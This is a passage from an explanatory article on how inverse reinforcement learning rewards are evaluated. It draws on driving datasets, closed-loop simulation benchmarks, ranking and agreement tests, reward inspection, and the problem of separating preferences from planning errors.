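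The paper proves a similar result for a demonstrator with slightly wrong beliefs about the dynamics, using rewards redistributed among an action's possible outcomes. In the Boltzmann model, however, a wrong β is harmless because it only changes the scale of the reward.

A third result is that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a reward that ranks policies in the opposite order. Such errors are inevitable with limited data, but the result is less worrying than it sounds because the reversed preference may be very weak. If the commuter takes the two routes 50.1% and 49.9% of the time, a few unusual mornings can reverse the apparent preference. STARC counts this as the largest possible error because it rescales all rewards to the same size, but a nearly indifferent commuter loses little by it.

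Like the earlier results on transfer, these are worst cases, and few methods would return 905 and −1,008 when −5 and −8 fit equally well. The paper notes that restricting the permitted rewards might avoid the problem, provided that the true reward is still among them. Some evidence also suggests that typical cases are milder. In gridworld experiments by Xu and colleagues, IRL methods usually did *better* with a discount factor below the expert's, at least as judged by the policy's actions. Still, the theorems show that a nearly correct model of the demonstrator guarantees very little by itself, so any reassurance has to come from restrictions on the reward or from tests.

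### What a synthetic expert can still test

A successful test with a synthetic expert shows that the method and its code can work when the method's assumptions hold. Some synthetic experts fit those assumptions especially well. For example, Orsini and colleagues trained their walking experts with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards varied behaviour much as the maximum-entropy model assumes people do.

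Experimenters can make the test harder while keeping the known reward. They could have the synthetic expert pause at random, stop once the door is nearly open, or plan only a few steps ahead, testing each change separately. If a method fails only when the expert stops early, its users know to check human recordings for early stops.

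## Tests on recorded human driving

Recorded driving gives IRL researchers huge numbers of unstaged human demonstrations. They have no true reward to compare the learned one against, so they mostly use the learned reward to predict what drivers did in held-out recordings and measure the error.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-entropy IRL this way in 2008. They collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map had over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles it covered on each type of road and the number of left turns. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then fitted a single reward for all the drivers to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

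For each test trip, the model received the start and the destination and predicted a route. The main score is the share of the actual route's distance that the predicted route also covers. If the commuter drives 10 miles and the prediction covers 8 of them, the score is 80%.

| Model | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
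| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The fastest-route model learns nothing from the taxis. It assumes that drivers minimise travel time, which it estimates from the speed of each road. It still comes within 6.4 points of the best method, which makes that method's score of 79% much less impressive.

In the action-based model, also called the Boltzmann model, the driver chooses separately at each junction. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the office, and two of them share their first road. The Boltzmann model gives the separate route a 50% probability and the other two 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives all three the same probability. But the highest-reward routes under the Boltzmann model's learned weights matched the taxis' recorded routes almost as well as maximum-entropy IRL did, so route matching barely distinguishes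 the two models.

The methods differ more clearly in average log-probability, which was −6.85 for maximum-entropy IRL and −7.91 for the action-based model. Maximum-entropy IRL therefore gave a typical route nearly three times the probability. However, these figures are for training routes according to the paper's text but for withheld routes according to the table's caption, so it isn't clear that the advantage extends to new trips.

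### Recordings of traffic

To study how hard someone brakes or how closely they follow the car in front, which a route doesn't show, researchers use trajectory datasets. These give the positions of many vehicles several times a second.

| Dataset | Recording method | Places | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | Fixed video cameras | Two highways and two city streets in the US | 45 minutes on each highway |
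| highD | Cameras on drones | German motorways | 16.5 hours, about 110,000 vehicles |
| INTERACTION | Drones and fixed cameras | Roundabouts, junctions and merges in several countries | About 40,000 vehicles |
| Waymo Open Motion | Sensors on Waymo's cars | US cities | 103,354 segments of 20 seconds |

The Waymo segments total about 574 hours. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that one vehicle in every scene is Waymo's own autonomous car. Experimenters who want human demonstrations should therefore generally take them from the surrounding vehicles.

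NGSIM is the oldest of the four, and many IRL studies use it. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data*, software extracted each vehicle's position from the video every tenth of a second. In *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, Coifman and Li (2017) call it the de facto standard in traffic research but note that a growing minority of researchers have found unrealistic relationships in the data. Coifman later re-extracted trajectories from the video by hand and found scale errors in the original conversion from image positions to road positions. The new version contains 23% more vehicles and tracks them over a 14% longer distance.

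Position errors are a particular problem for IRL because rewards for driving usually include acceleration. The simplest estimate of acceleration uses three successive positions:

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / 0.1².

If the current position is wrong by 10 cm, the acceleration estimate is wrong by 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of a falling object. An IRL method applied to such data might infer a reward that gives little weight to comfort. Experimenters therefore smooth the recordings first, and the weight they infer for comfort depends partly on how much they smooth.

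### A reward for each driver

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a separate reward to each of 100 NGSIM drivers on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. They took 50 five-second scenes from each driver's 50- to 70-second recording, trained on 35 chosen at random, and tested on the other 15.

Maximum-entropy IRL needs to compare the driver's path with every alternative, which is impossible when speed and steering can vary continuously. Huang and colleagues replaced the full set of alternatives with a short list:

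1. They generate up to 33 smooth candidate paths for each scene. These combine 11 final speeds, from 5 m/s below the current speed to 5 m/s above it, with staying in the lane or moving one lane left or right.
2. They simulate each candidate among the surrounding cars and add up its features. These are speed, acceleration in each direction, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), closeness to the cars in front and behind, collisions, and how much other cars have to brake.
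3. They fit a weight for each feature by maximum-entropy IRL, treating the candidates as the only paths the driver could have taken. The weight on collisions is the exception, fixed at −10.

The closeness feature for the car in front is e^(−h), where h is the number of seconds the driver would take to reach that car's current position. It is 0.37 for a gap of one second and 0.05 for a gap of three.

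#### Scoring the predictions

Huang and colleagues used the first two of the following measures to follow training and a version of the last to test the result:

- *Feature difference* is the distance between the driver's feature totals and the model's expected totals.
- *Log-likelihood* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the driver's real path.
- *Average displacement error* is the distance between the predicted and real positions, averaged over the whole path. *Final displacement error* is the distance at the end. If a prediction misses by 0, 1 and 5 m at three successive moments, the average error is 2 m and the final error is 5 m.

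Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* that a small difference in average features does not guarantee that the model's paths match the driver's. For example, if a driver changes lanes in half of the scenes and the model changes lanes only in the other half, their totals could agree even though the model is wrong in every scene.

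Log-likelihood avoids this problem, but it depends on the list of candidates. The personal rewards reached an average of −2.06 in training, equivalent to a probability of about 13%. Guessing equally among the candidates would give −3.50 with 33 candidates and −2.30 with ten, so scores from studies with different lists aren't comparable.

For the main results, Huang and colleagues reported the smallest final displacement error among the three most probable candidates. The baselines were a constant-velocity model and a pair of traffic formulas: the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap in front, and MOBIL, which determines when the car changes lanes.

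| Model | Predictions allowed | Training error (m) | Test error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward | 3 | 1.57 | 2.07 |
| Shared reward | 3 | 2.23 | 2.68 |
| IDM and MOBIL | 1 | – | 4.50 |
| Constant velocity | 1 | – | 4.99 |

Scoring a model by the best of its three likeliest predictions makes it look more accurate. If the likeliest prediction ends 4 m from where the driver ended, and the other two end 1 m and 6 m away, the score is 1 m. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model's errors were spread evenly between 0 and 8 m, one prediction would miss by 4 m on average, while the best of three independent predictions would miss by 2 m.

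The spacing of Huang and colleagues' candidates has an effect similar to the one independent predictions would have. Raising the final speed by 1 m/s moves the end of a 5-second path forward by about 2.5 m. If the three most likely candidates stay in the right lane and have neighbouring speeds, one of them will end within about 1.25 m of the driver whenever the middle one is within 3.75 m. Much of the lead over the traffic formulas could therefore come from the scoring, since each formula made only one prediction. Reporting the error of the single most likely candidate as well would be fairer.

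The comparison between personal and shared rewards doesn't have this problem, since both got three attempts. But its scenes must overlap, because fifty scenes of 5 seconds can't otherwise fit into about a minute. If they are evenly spaced, they start about a second apart, so neighbouring scenes share about 4 of their 5 seconds. With a random split, about 92% of the test scenes (excluding the first and last in each recording) would have at least one neighbour in the training set.

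This overlap favours the personal rewards, because each was trained on almost the same seconds of the same driver's behaviour as it was tested on. The shared reward was trained on 150 scenes from only 20 vehicles. Drivers probably do differ, but some of the 0.6 m advantage may come from the overlap. Training on the first 40 seconds of each recording and testing on the rest would have been a better check.

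### When other cars follow their recordings

In an *open-loop* test, the model makes predictions that don't affect what happens next in the recording. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives a simulated car, and each decision affects the situation it faces next, so small errors can build up, as they do in behavioural cloning (BC).

Readers can't tell from the term "displacement error" which kind of test a study used. *Waymax* (2023), which describes a driving simulator, calculates it in closed loop, as the distance between the simulated car and its recorded path.

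The simplest way to simulate the other cars in a closed-loop test is to replay their recorded paths, but replayed cars don't react to the model. If the model brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind runs into it, whereas a real driver would have slowed down. Montali and colleagues say that replayed cars greatly exaggerate how aggressive people are, while cars that follow rules such as IDM are too accommodating. The same model can therefore look dangerous in one simulation and safe in the other.

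Replay can also distort the learned reward. In Huang and colleagues' usual simulation, a car follows its recording until the gap in front becomes too small, and IDM then takes over. When they switched off these reactions, the training error of the shared reward fell from 2.23 to 2.16 m, but its test error rose from 2.68 to 3.17 m. The personal rewards showed the same pattern, with smaller changes. Huang and colleagues suggest that replay makes some reasonable candidate paths look like crashes. The driver's own path rarely has this problem, because the recorded cars were already responding to it. The model can then fit the driver's choice partly because the alternatives appear to crash, even if the reward doesn't capture why the driver preferred that path.

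Recorded traffic can also reveal what the driver did next. If another driver slowed down to let the commuter in, the gap is already in the recording when the model predicts the lane change. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recorded futures of nearby cars with forecasts, the test error rose from 2.07 to 2.32 m for the personal rewards, but only from 2.68 to 2.72 m for the shared reward. The forecasts were inaccurate, which may explain some of the increase. But a car on a real road also has to rely on forecasts, so the higher errors are more relevant for planning with these rewards.

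### Good predictions and good driving

A model that predicts drivers well may still drive badly. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. nuPlan's open-loop score measures how closely an 8-second forecast matches the human driver's path. Its closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort, safe distances and keeping to the speed limit, and usually falls to zero for a scene if the planner causes a crash or leaves the road. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

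| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, others replayed | Closed loop, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

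Without the hybrid and the recorded path, the correlation between the open-loop score and the closed-loop score with reacting traffic is −0.92. PDM-Open, the best forecaster, receives only the car's recent motion and the centre line of its route, so it can't react to other vehicles to avoid them. At the other extreme, IDM may choose a different lane from the human driver, which makes its forecast inaccurate but can be safe.

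A planner's open-loop score may depend very little on how the car drives. PDM-Hybrid scores 84 and PDM-Closed scores 42, although both produce the same driving. nuPlan's controller uses only the first 2 seconds of each plan, and PDM-Hybrid changes only the part after that.

The closed-loop scores have weaknesses too, so a planner can score higher than a person without driving more like one. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage when the surrounding cars also follow IDM. PDM-Closed chooses among candidate paths with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's. The human driver's recorded path scores only 80 when the other cars react, partly because the controller sometimes fails to follow it closely.

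None of these planners learned its reward by IRL, so the results don't show how well an IRL planner would drive. But PDM-Closed works much like Huang and colleagues' model. PDM-Closed generates 15 candidates, simulates them, and picks the highest-scoring one. A learned reward could replace its hand-written scoring function. A low displacement error would then be poor evidence that the resulting planner would drive safely.

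Full closed-loop simulation takes more computation and needs a believable model of the other drivers. As a compromise, *NAVSIM* (2024) scores the planned path in a short simulation where the other cars don't react. Its score correlates with closed-loop performance better than nuPlan's open-loop score does.

### Realistic traffic

Simulated traffic is meant to reproduce the whole range of human behaviour, so the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures *distributional realism*. A low *collision rate*, the share of simulated cars or scenes with a collision, isn't enough because the rate can be zero if the cars never move. Each entry simulates 32 possible versions of the next 8 seconds. For nine measurements, including speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions, the organisers make a histogram from the simulations and look up the probability of what really happened. They average the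 logarithms of these probabilities over time and convert the result back to a probability. If the recorded speeds at two moments have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the score for speed is √(0.5 × 0.125) = 0.25. The total score is a weighted average in which collisions and leaving the road count double.

| Method | Realism (higher is better) | Average displacement error (m) | Same, best of 32 (m) |
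|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.287 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| Wayformer, one future repeated | 0.575 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| MTR+++ | 0.608 | 2.13 | 1.68 |
| MVTE | 0.645 | 3.86 | 1.67 |
| The recording itself | 0.722 | 0 | 0 |

MVTE scored highest on realism, although its average displacement error was nearly twice that of MTR+++. If drivers at a junction turn left half the time and right half the time, a realistic simulator should produce both turns, so half of its simulations will be far from what the recorded driver did. In this comparison, the error of the best simulation agrees better with the realism score than the average error does. The error of the best of many simulations is therefore a reasonable measure of whether a model covers the plausible futures, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the model gives higher probability to the likely ones.

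The recording scores below 1 because the histograms combine different moments. A driver who speeds up from 10 to 15 m/s contributes both speeds to the same histogram, so neither gets a probability of 1. Montali and colleagues treat 0.722 as a practical upper limit.

Recent studies often report several measures. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) gives collision rates and displacement errors at half-second intervals, which shows when a simulated car starts to drift. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports the Waymo realism score and the rates of abnormal events among all moving vehicles.

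### Preferences behind the predictions

Some IRL studies use prediction to test what drivers care about. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) tests whether people try not to inconvenience others. The researchers fitted rewards with and without a courtesy feature to 100 NGSIM lane changes and tested them on another 53. The reward with courtesy reproduced the human driving better. Huang and colleagues similarly found that removing the feature for making other cars brake raised the test error from 2.07 to 2.20 m for the personal rewards and from 2.68 to 3.41 m for the shared one.

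These results are good evidence that the courtesy feature helps to predict driving, but weaker evidence that drivers are courteous. Someone who cuts in and forces the car behind to brake also risks being hit. The models penalize closeness to the car behind, but if that penalty is a poor measure of people's fear of a crash, the courtesy feature may be making up for the error.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, learned a distribution of rewards instead of a single one. They also asked people to interpret the driving, and found that the driving styles they extracted matched the participants' interpretations. This usefully supplements displacement errors, though observers and the model may make the same mistakes about a driver's motives.

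Prediction scores also differ little between IRL methods. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) found that learned rewards predicted human driving much better than hand-tuned ones, but maximum-entropy IRL was only slightly better than a maximum-margin method.

For a car that has to merge among human drivers, the main goal is to predict what those drivers will do. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) argues that researchers should test a driver model on natural human driving before using it in a real vehicle, because the vehicle would act on the model's false predictions. Recorded driving works well for this test if the recorded traffic resembles the traffic the car will meet.

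Testing in similar traffic is a weakness for a scientist who wants to know the driver's reward. Suppose that in the morning rush, accelerating always raises Huang and colleagues' speed feature by 0.1 and lowers their feature for closeness to the car behind by the same amount. A driver who likes speed might have a weight of 2 on speed and 0 on closeness, while a driver who dislikes being followed might have a weight of 0 on speed and −2 on closeness. Accelerating adds 0.2 to the reward in both cases, so the two rewards give the same predictions and get the same score. On an empty road, only the first driver would still have a reason to accelerate.

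Huang and colleagues trained and tested on the same 15 minutes of morning traffic, which may contain few scenes that distinguish such rewards. Testing on a quiet German motorway in highD would add variety, but a failure there might only mean that German drivers have different preferences. Following the same people through different conditions would be better. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 drivers at all hours for 12 weeks, so an experimenter could fit a reward to each driver's daytime trips and use it to predict that driver's routes at night.

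## Judging a reward when the true one is unknown

Researchers who apply IRL to drivers, animals or museum visitors do not know the true reward, so they have to evaluate the learned one in other ways. They mostly test its predictions or ask people what they think of it, but a badly wrong reward can pass any one of these checks.

### Predicting held-out behaviour

The most common substitute is to hold back some of the behaviour and calculate how probable it is under the learned reward. The usual score is the average log-likelihood,

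(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ),

where the sum runs over N held-out choices and π is the policy that the assumed model of the demonstrator gives for the learned reward. A perfect prediction scores 0, and worse ones score below 0.

Suppose someone follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and only chooses between A, with a reward of 1, and B, with a reward of 0. They pick A with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Two IRL methods recover the rewards of A and B exactly, but they give different rewards to C, an option the person was never offered.

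| Learned reward for C | Probability of A, from A and B | Average log-likelihood | Probability of A, from all three | Probability of C, from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.73 | −0.58 | 0.73 | 0.002 |
| +5 | 0.73 | −0.58 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Both rewards get the best score any model of this person could get. More held-out data wouldn't distinguish them, because every held-out choice is also between A and B.

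When the behaviour consists of paths, researchers often measure the distance between simulated and recorded paths instead. Rusu and colleagues trained on 18 of their 26 recorded museum visits, kept 4 for validation and tested on the last 4. For each test visit, they simulated ten visitors from the same starting point and calculated the average and final displacement errors. Their more strongly curved hyperbolic reward had the lowest error on both measures and used 15 parameters, compared with 1,601 for a neural network.

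The test set had only four visits, though, and the final error is a weak measure in this gallery. Every visitor in the analysis started and finished at the exit, so a simulated visitor who never moved would have a final error close to zero.

Chen and colleagues tested PIRO on twenty 12-minute videos of a group of meerkats in a zoo. The model has to predict which of 25 actions one animal takes, given which of ten zones it is in and how many other meerkats are near or far. Ten of the actions are moves between zones, and the rest are behaviours within a zone. The researchers compared how often real and simulated meerkats moved between zones, and PIRO had the lowest error, followed by AIRL and IQ-Learn.

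This measure discards much of what the model predicts. A simulated meerkat could make the right number of trips to the feeding area at the wrong moments, or do the wrong things once it arrived, and still score well. Counting the real animals' moves would reproduce the frequencies without inferring any reward, so behavioural cloning (BC) is an essential control for this kind of test.

### Predicting behaviour after a change

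Offering the person C would quickly show which of the two rewards in the table is better. If the person still chose A, that single choice would be about 41 times as probable under the reward that gives C −5 as under the one that gives C +5.

Such a test works like a transfer test, except that the experimenter scores the new policy by how well it predicts the demonstrator's behaviour in the changed conditions, not by the true reward. This can expose a reward that merely restates old behaviour. Suppose the ring road averages 7 minutes and the bridge takes 10, and the commuter takes the ring road on 75% of mornings and the bridge on the rest. The log-probability reward of ln 0.75 for the ring road and ln 0.25 for the bridge fits perfectly, and so does a reward of −0.37 per minute. If roadworks raise the ring road's average to 15 minutes, the log-probability reward still predicts that the commuter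 will take it on 75% of mornings, while the reward per minute predicts 14%.

The museum and meerkat studies both tested their models in the setting used for training. Zookeepers could make the meerkat test much more informative by moving the food and seeing whether the old reward predicts where the animals go.

A failed prediction can be hard to interpret because the demonstrator may have changed along with the conditions. A commuter who hasn't heard about the roadworks will keep taking the ring road for a few days, which would make the log-probability reward look better than it is.

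### Ranking better and worse behaviour

A ranking test uses people's judgements, or some other measure of quality, instead of more demonstrations. The experimenter collects good and bad trajectories, scores each with the learned reward, and checks whether the good ones score higher.

Chen and colleagues used this test to compare LFIRL with other methods on the block-pushing task Push-T and the robot-hand pen task. They assembled equal numbers of high-quality and low-quality trajectories and measured how often each method's reward classified them correctly. Random guessing would average 50%. Rewards from one baseline, Offline ML-IRL, classified 66% of trajectories correctly on the pen task but only 43% on Push-T.

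Both tasks do have a true reward, so they also provide a check on the ranking test. For individual steps on Push-T, Offline ML-IRL's rewards had a correlation of 0.45 with the true ones, although they classified whole trajectories worse than chance. The two measurements may use different samples, so they don't contradict each other. Episode length could also explain the difference, if a trajectory's score is the sum of its rewards. A good trajectory that finishes in 50 steps with a reward of 0.8 per step scores 40, while a bad one that lasts 300 steps at 0.2 per step scores 60. Reporting the average reward per step alongside the total would show whether this had happened.

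*Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) takes a more informal approach, plotting the learned reward over the course of successful and failed episodes of three robot tasks. In a failed attempt to push a box, the reward shows no progress because the box never moves towards the goal. In a failed attempt to put a peg in a box, the reward rises until the peg goes into the table. Unlike a single accuracy figure, such plots can show where a reward goes wrong, but the paper analyses only three examples per task.

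People often find it easier to compare trajectories than to label them good or bad. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC) for this purpose, and some researchers have since used it to compare learned rewards with true ones. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula for a set of pairs:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

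P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The TAC ranges from −1 to 1. For example, a person's ranking of four trajectories gives six pairs. If the reward puts four pairs in the same order as the person, reverses one and ties one, the TAC is 3/√(6 × 5), or about 0.55.

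With few comparisons, TAC is too noisy to be useful. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used it to filter candidate rewards for a racing game before training policies on them. A later analysis with 400 preferences found that TAC reliably predicted which rewards would succeed only when there were enough preferences. The main experiments collected just 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, so the filter probably helped little. With 10 preferences, a reward that ordered pairs at random would still agree with at least 7 of them 17% of the time.

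Results also vary widely between tasks. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares five methods that learn rewards from human feedback, using tasks where the true reward is known. Its own method, R4, has the highest TAC on a walking task (0.72) and a standing task (0.63), but comes fourth on a running task, with 0.60 against the best method's 0.88. So a good ranking score on one task is little reason to trust the same method on another.

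Ranking trajectories doesn't help with option C either, unless some of them include it. Experimenters who can collect human judgements should therefore collect some on unusual behaviour, such as trajectories from policies trained on the learned reward, instead of on more examples of ordinary success and failure.

### Agreement between learned rewards

If several IRL methods recover the same reward, or one method recovers it from several datasets, this seems to be evidence that the reward is right. Gleave and colleagues suggest using EPIC distances to cluster learned rewards when the true reward is unknown. They argue that larger clusters are more likely to be correct because several methods reached a similar result.

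If the EPIC distance between two learned rewards is above 0, at least one of them must be wrong, even when the true reward is unknown. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between the two is never more than the sum of their distances from the true reward. If they are 0.4 apart, at least one must be 0.2 or more from the true reward. If they are 0 apart, neither is necessarily correct, because both could be at any distance from the true reward.

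Methods can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the demonstrator. In the example with three options, if two methods gave C rewards of −5 and +5, the experimenter would at least see that the data don't determine C's reward. But many methods penalise large rewards to prevent overfitting, and two such methods might both give C a reward of 0 solely because of the penalty.

Methods can also share a wrong model of the demonstrator. LFIRL assumes that the expert starts from a *reference policy* μ, a sort of habit, and departs from it to get more reward:

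π(a|s) is proportional to μ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/ε),

where ε is the temperature. The commuter's split of 75% to 25% can then mean very different things. If the habit is to take each road half the time, the ring road must have a Q-value higher by 1.10ε. If the habit is already 75% to 25%, the commuter is indifferent. If it is 90% to 10%, the commuter prefers the bridge by 1.10ε. Maximum-entropy IRL, IQ-Learn and AIRL normally assume an even split, so they could all agree that the commuter likes the ring road, and all be wrong.

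Chen and colleagues found that replacing LFIRL's uniform reference policy with a Gaussian one lowered policies' returns from 285 to 208 on a swimming robot but raised them from 3,414 to 3,868 on Hopper. They note that demonstrations alone generally aren't enough to separate an unknown reference policy from the reward.

Agreement is therefore most convincing when the rewards come from methods that make different assumptions or from different kinds of data. If a reward inferred from the commuter's driving matched one inferred from their answers to a questionnaire, that would be better evidence than agreement among ten IRL methods applied to the same recordings.

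### Inspecting the reward

Inspection means examining how the learned reward works instead of what behaviour it predicts. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applies two techniques for interpreting neural networks. A *saliency map* shows which parts of the input the reward is most sensitive to. A *counterfactual input* is a made-up situation used to test a guess about what the network is doing.

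They trained a reward network by regression on true rewards, which should be easier than IRL. In their gridworld, a goal appears in one of two corners, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for moving onto it. The network receives images of the grid before and after each move. It needs the first image to locate the goal and the second to determine whether the agent has covered it. The saliency map showed that the network used almost only the second image.

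Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, which was to output 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if not. This works in the original gridworld because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. They tested the guess with three made-up images:

- With no goal anywhere, the output was close to 1, when it should have been 0.
- With two goals, one of them covered by the agent, the output was close to 0, when it should have been 1.
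- With many goals, the output was negative, when it should have been 1.

Held-out data from the original gridworld would not have revealed any of this, since the learned reward closely matches the true one there.

But in a new gridworld with a goal in each corner, new policies trained on the faulty reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. The network output about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. The error found by inspection did not matter here, but Michaud and colleagues point out that it would matter a great deal if the gridworld contained an object that removed all the goals, because an agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to it.

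Michaud and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the video game Seaquest. The reward network responded most to the score on the screen, which changes when the player earns a point. Removing the score made the network's output much noisier, yet a policy trained on the noisy reward performed somewhat comparably. In Breakout, where the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful, the network responded to the ball instead. They recommend hiding the score when using such games to test IRL.

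Shaping makes rewards harder to inspect because a correct reward can look wrong. The commuter's shaped rewards of −33, +14.5 and −7 are equivalent to −5, −10 and −2, but someone reading them would conclude that the commuter prefers the slowest road. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) proposed converting a reward into a simpler equivalent one before plotting it, and found that this often made rewards much easier to understand.

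Someone inspecting a recovered reward can also mistake a feature of the method for a feature of the person. Rusu and colleagues varied the distances to two museum exhibits at a time, holding everything else fixed, and looked for interactions, meaning effects on the reward that the two distances could not produce separately. Only the hyperbolic rewards showed any, and the strongest all involved one of two particular exhibits. But the formula for hyperbolic distance almost guarantees some interaction between features, while the formula for ordinary squared distance rules it out. The neural network could have represented an interaction but showed none, which is a reason to doubt that the interactions in the hyperbolic rewards come from the person.

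Rusu and colleagues recognised this problem and devised a comparison that doesn't depend on the reward. For each pair of exhibits, they calculated whether visitors who came close to one also tended to come close to the other. The check is sensible, but it can't fully separate preferences from layout, because visitors who approach one exhibit will usually pass close to its neighbours whether or not they like them.

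### Questions and expert judgement

An experimenter can query a reward and compare its outputs with a person's answers, without examining the reward's internal workings. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, describe this as a driver's test, which should establish with as few questions as possible whether an agent's values agree with a human's. They tested the approach in gridworlds and a simulated driving task, and proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify agreement across infinitely many environments.

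A simple case shows how this can work. Suppose the commuter cares only about minutes and tolls, and will pay £1 to save 2 minutes or more. We can test whether the learned reward favours paying £1 to save 3 minutes, and whether it favours paying £1 to save 1 minute. If the answers are yes and no, as the commuter's would be, £1 must be worth between 1 and 3 minutes under the learned reward. These two questions are enough to show that a planner using that reward will make the same choices as the commuter in any town where every toll saves either more than 3 minutes per pound or less than 1, however many roads the town has.

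The guarantee depends on the list of features. If the learned reward also gives a bonus for passing petrol stations, perhaps because the demonstrated routes often passed one, it could match the correct answers to both questions and still lead to a bad route. The test also requires the person's answers to reflect what they really want. This is a particular problem for values that people can't easily put into words, which Brown and colleagues treat as a separate case.

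Sometimes the only available check is to have an expert in the field review the reward or the behaviour it leads to. This matters most in areas such as medicine, where trying out a policy to test its reward could harm patients. Suppose a method infers from hospital records that doctors value giving a strong antibiotic for its own sake. A clinician might realise that doctors gave it to the patients who looked most ill, and that the records didn't include how patients looked. The statistical tests above would probably miss this, because the held-out records have the same gap.

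Experts are less reliable at confirming a reward than at rejecting one. A clinician may approve a reward because it describes how doctors are supposed to decide, when the aim was to learn how they actually decide. A stronger test than asking whether the learned reward looks reasonable would be to have several experts choose between it and a few plausible alternatives, without telling them which is which.

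### Separating preferences from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer about a person's reward without assuming anything about how that person plans.

They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and forgetfulness. The observer knows the person's policy π and the environment perfectly, and looks for pairs with p(R) = π. The result mentioned earlier, that any reward can explain any behaviour, follows because the planner could return π whatever the reward.

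Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three of the simplest pairs are useless:

- a planner that always follows π, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
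- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

Each useless pair of planner and reward can be written as a program for π plus a few instructions. No pair that produces π can be much simpler, because running its planner on its reward gives π, so a program for the pair is almost a program for π. If the shortest program for the commuter's policy has 10,000 symbols, programs for the useless pairs might have 10,050, and a program for any other pair could not have many fewer than 10,000. A realistic account, in which the commuter dislikes delays but overestimates the risk of jams, therefore can't be much simpler than the useless pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will be more complex.

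Reversing both the planner and the reward in the realistic account gives an opposite account that is about equally simple and produces the same policy. In it, the commuter wants delays but plans so badly that he tends to avoid them. Both accounts predict the same behavior in every environment, so changing the conditions can't rule out the opposite one.

If the observer can't rule out any reward, the possible regret is very large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

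One weakness of the argument is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. This doesn't seem to help much, since choosing that language would require already knowing the true pair.

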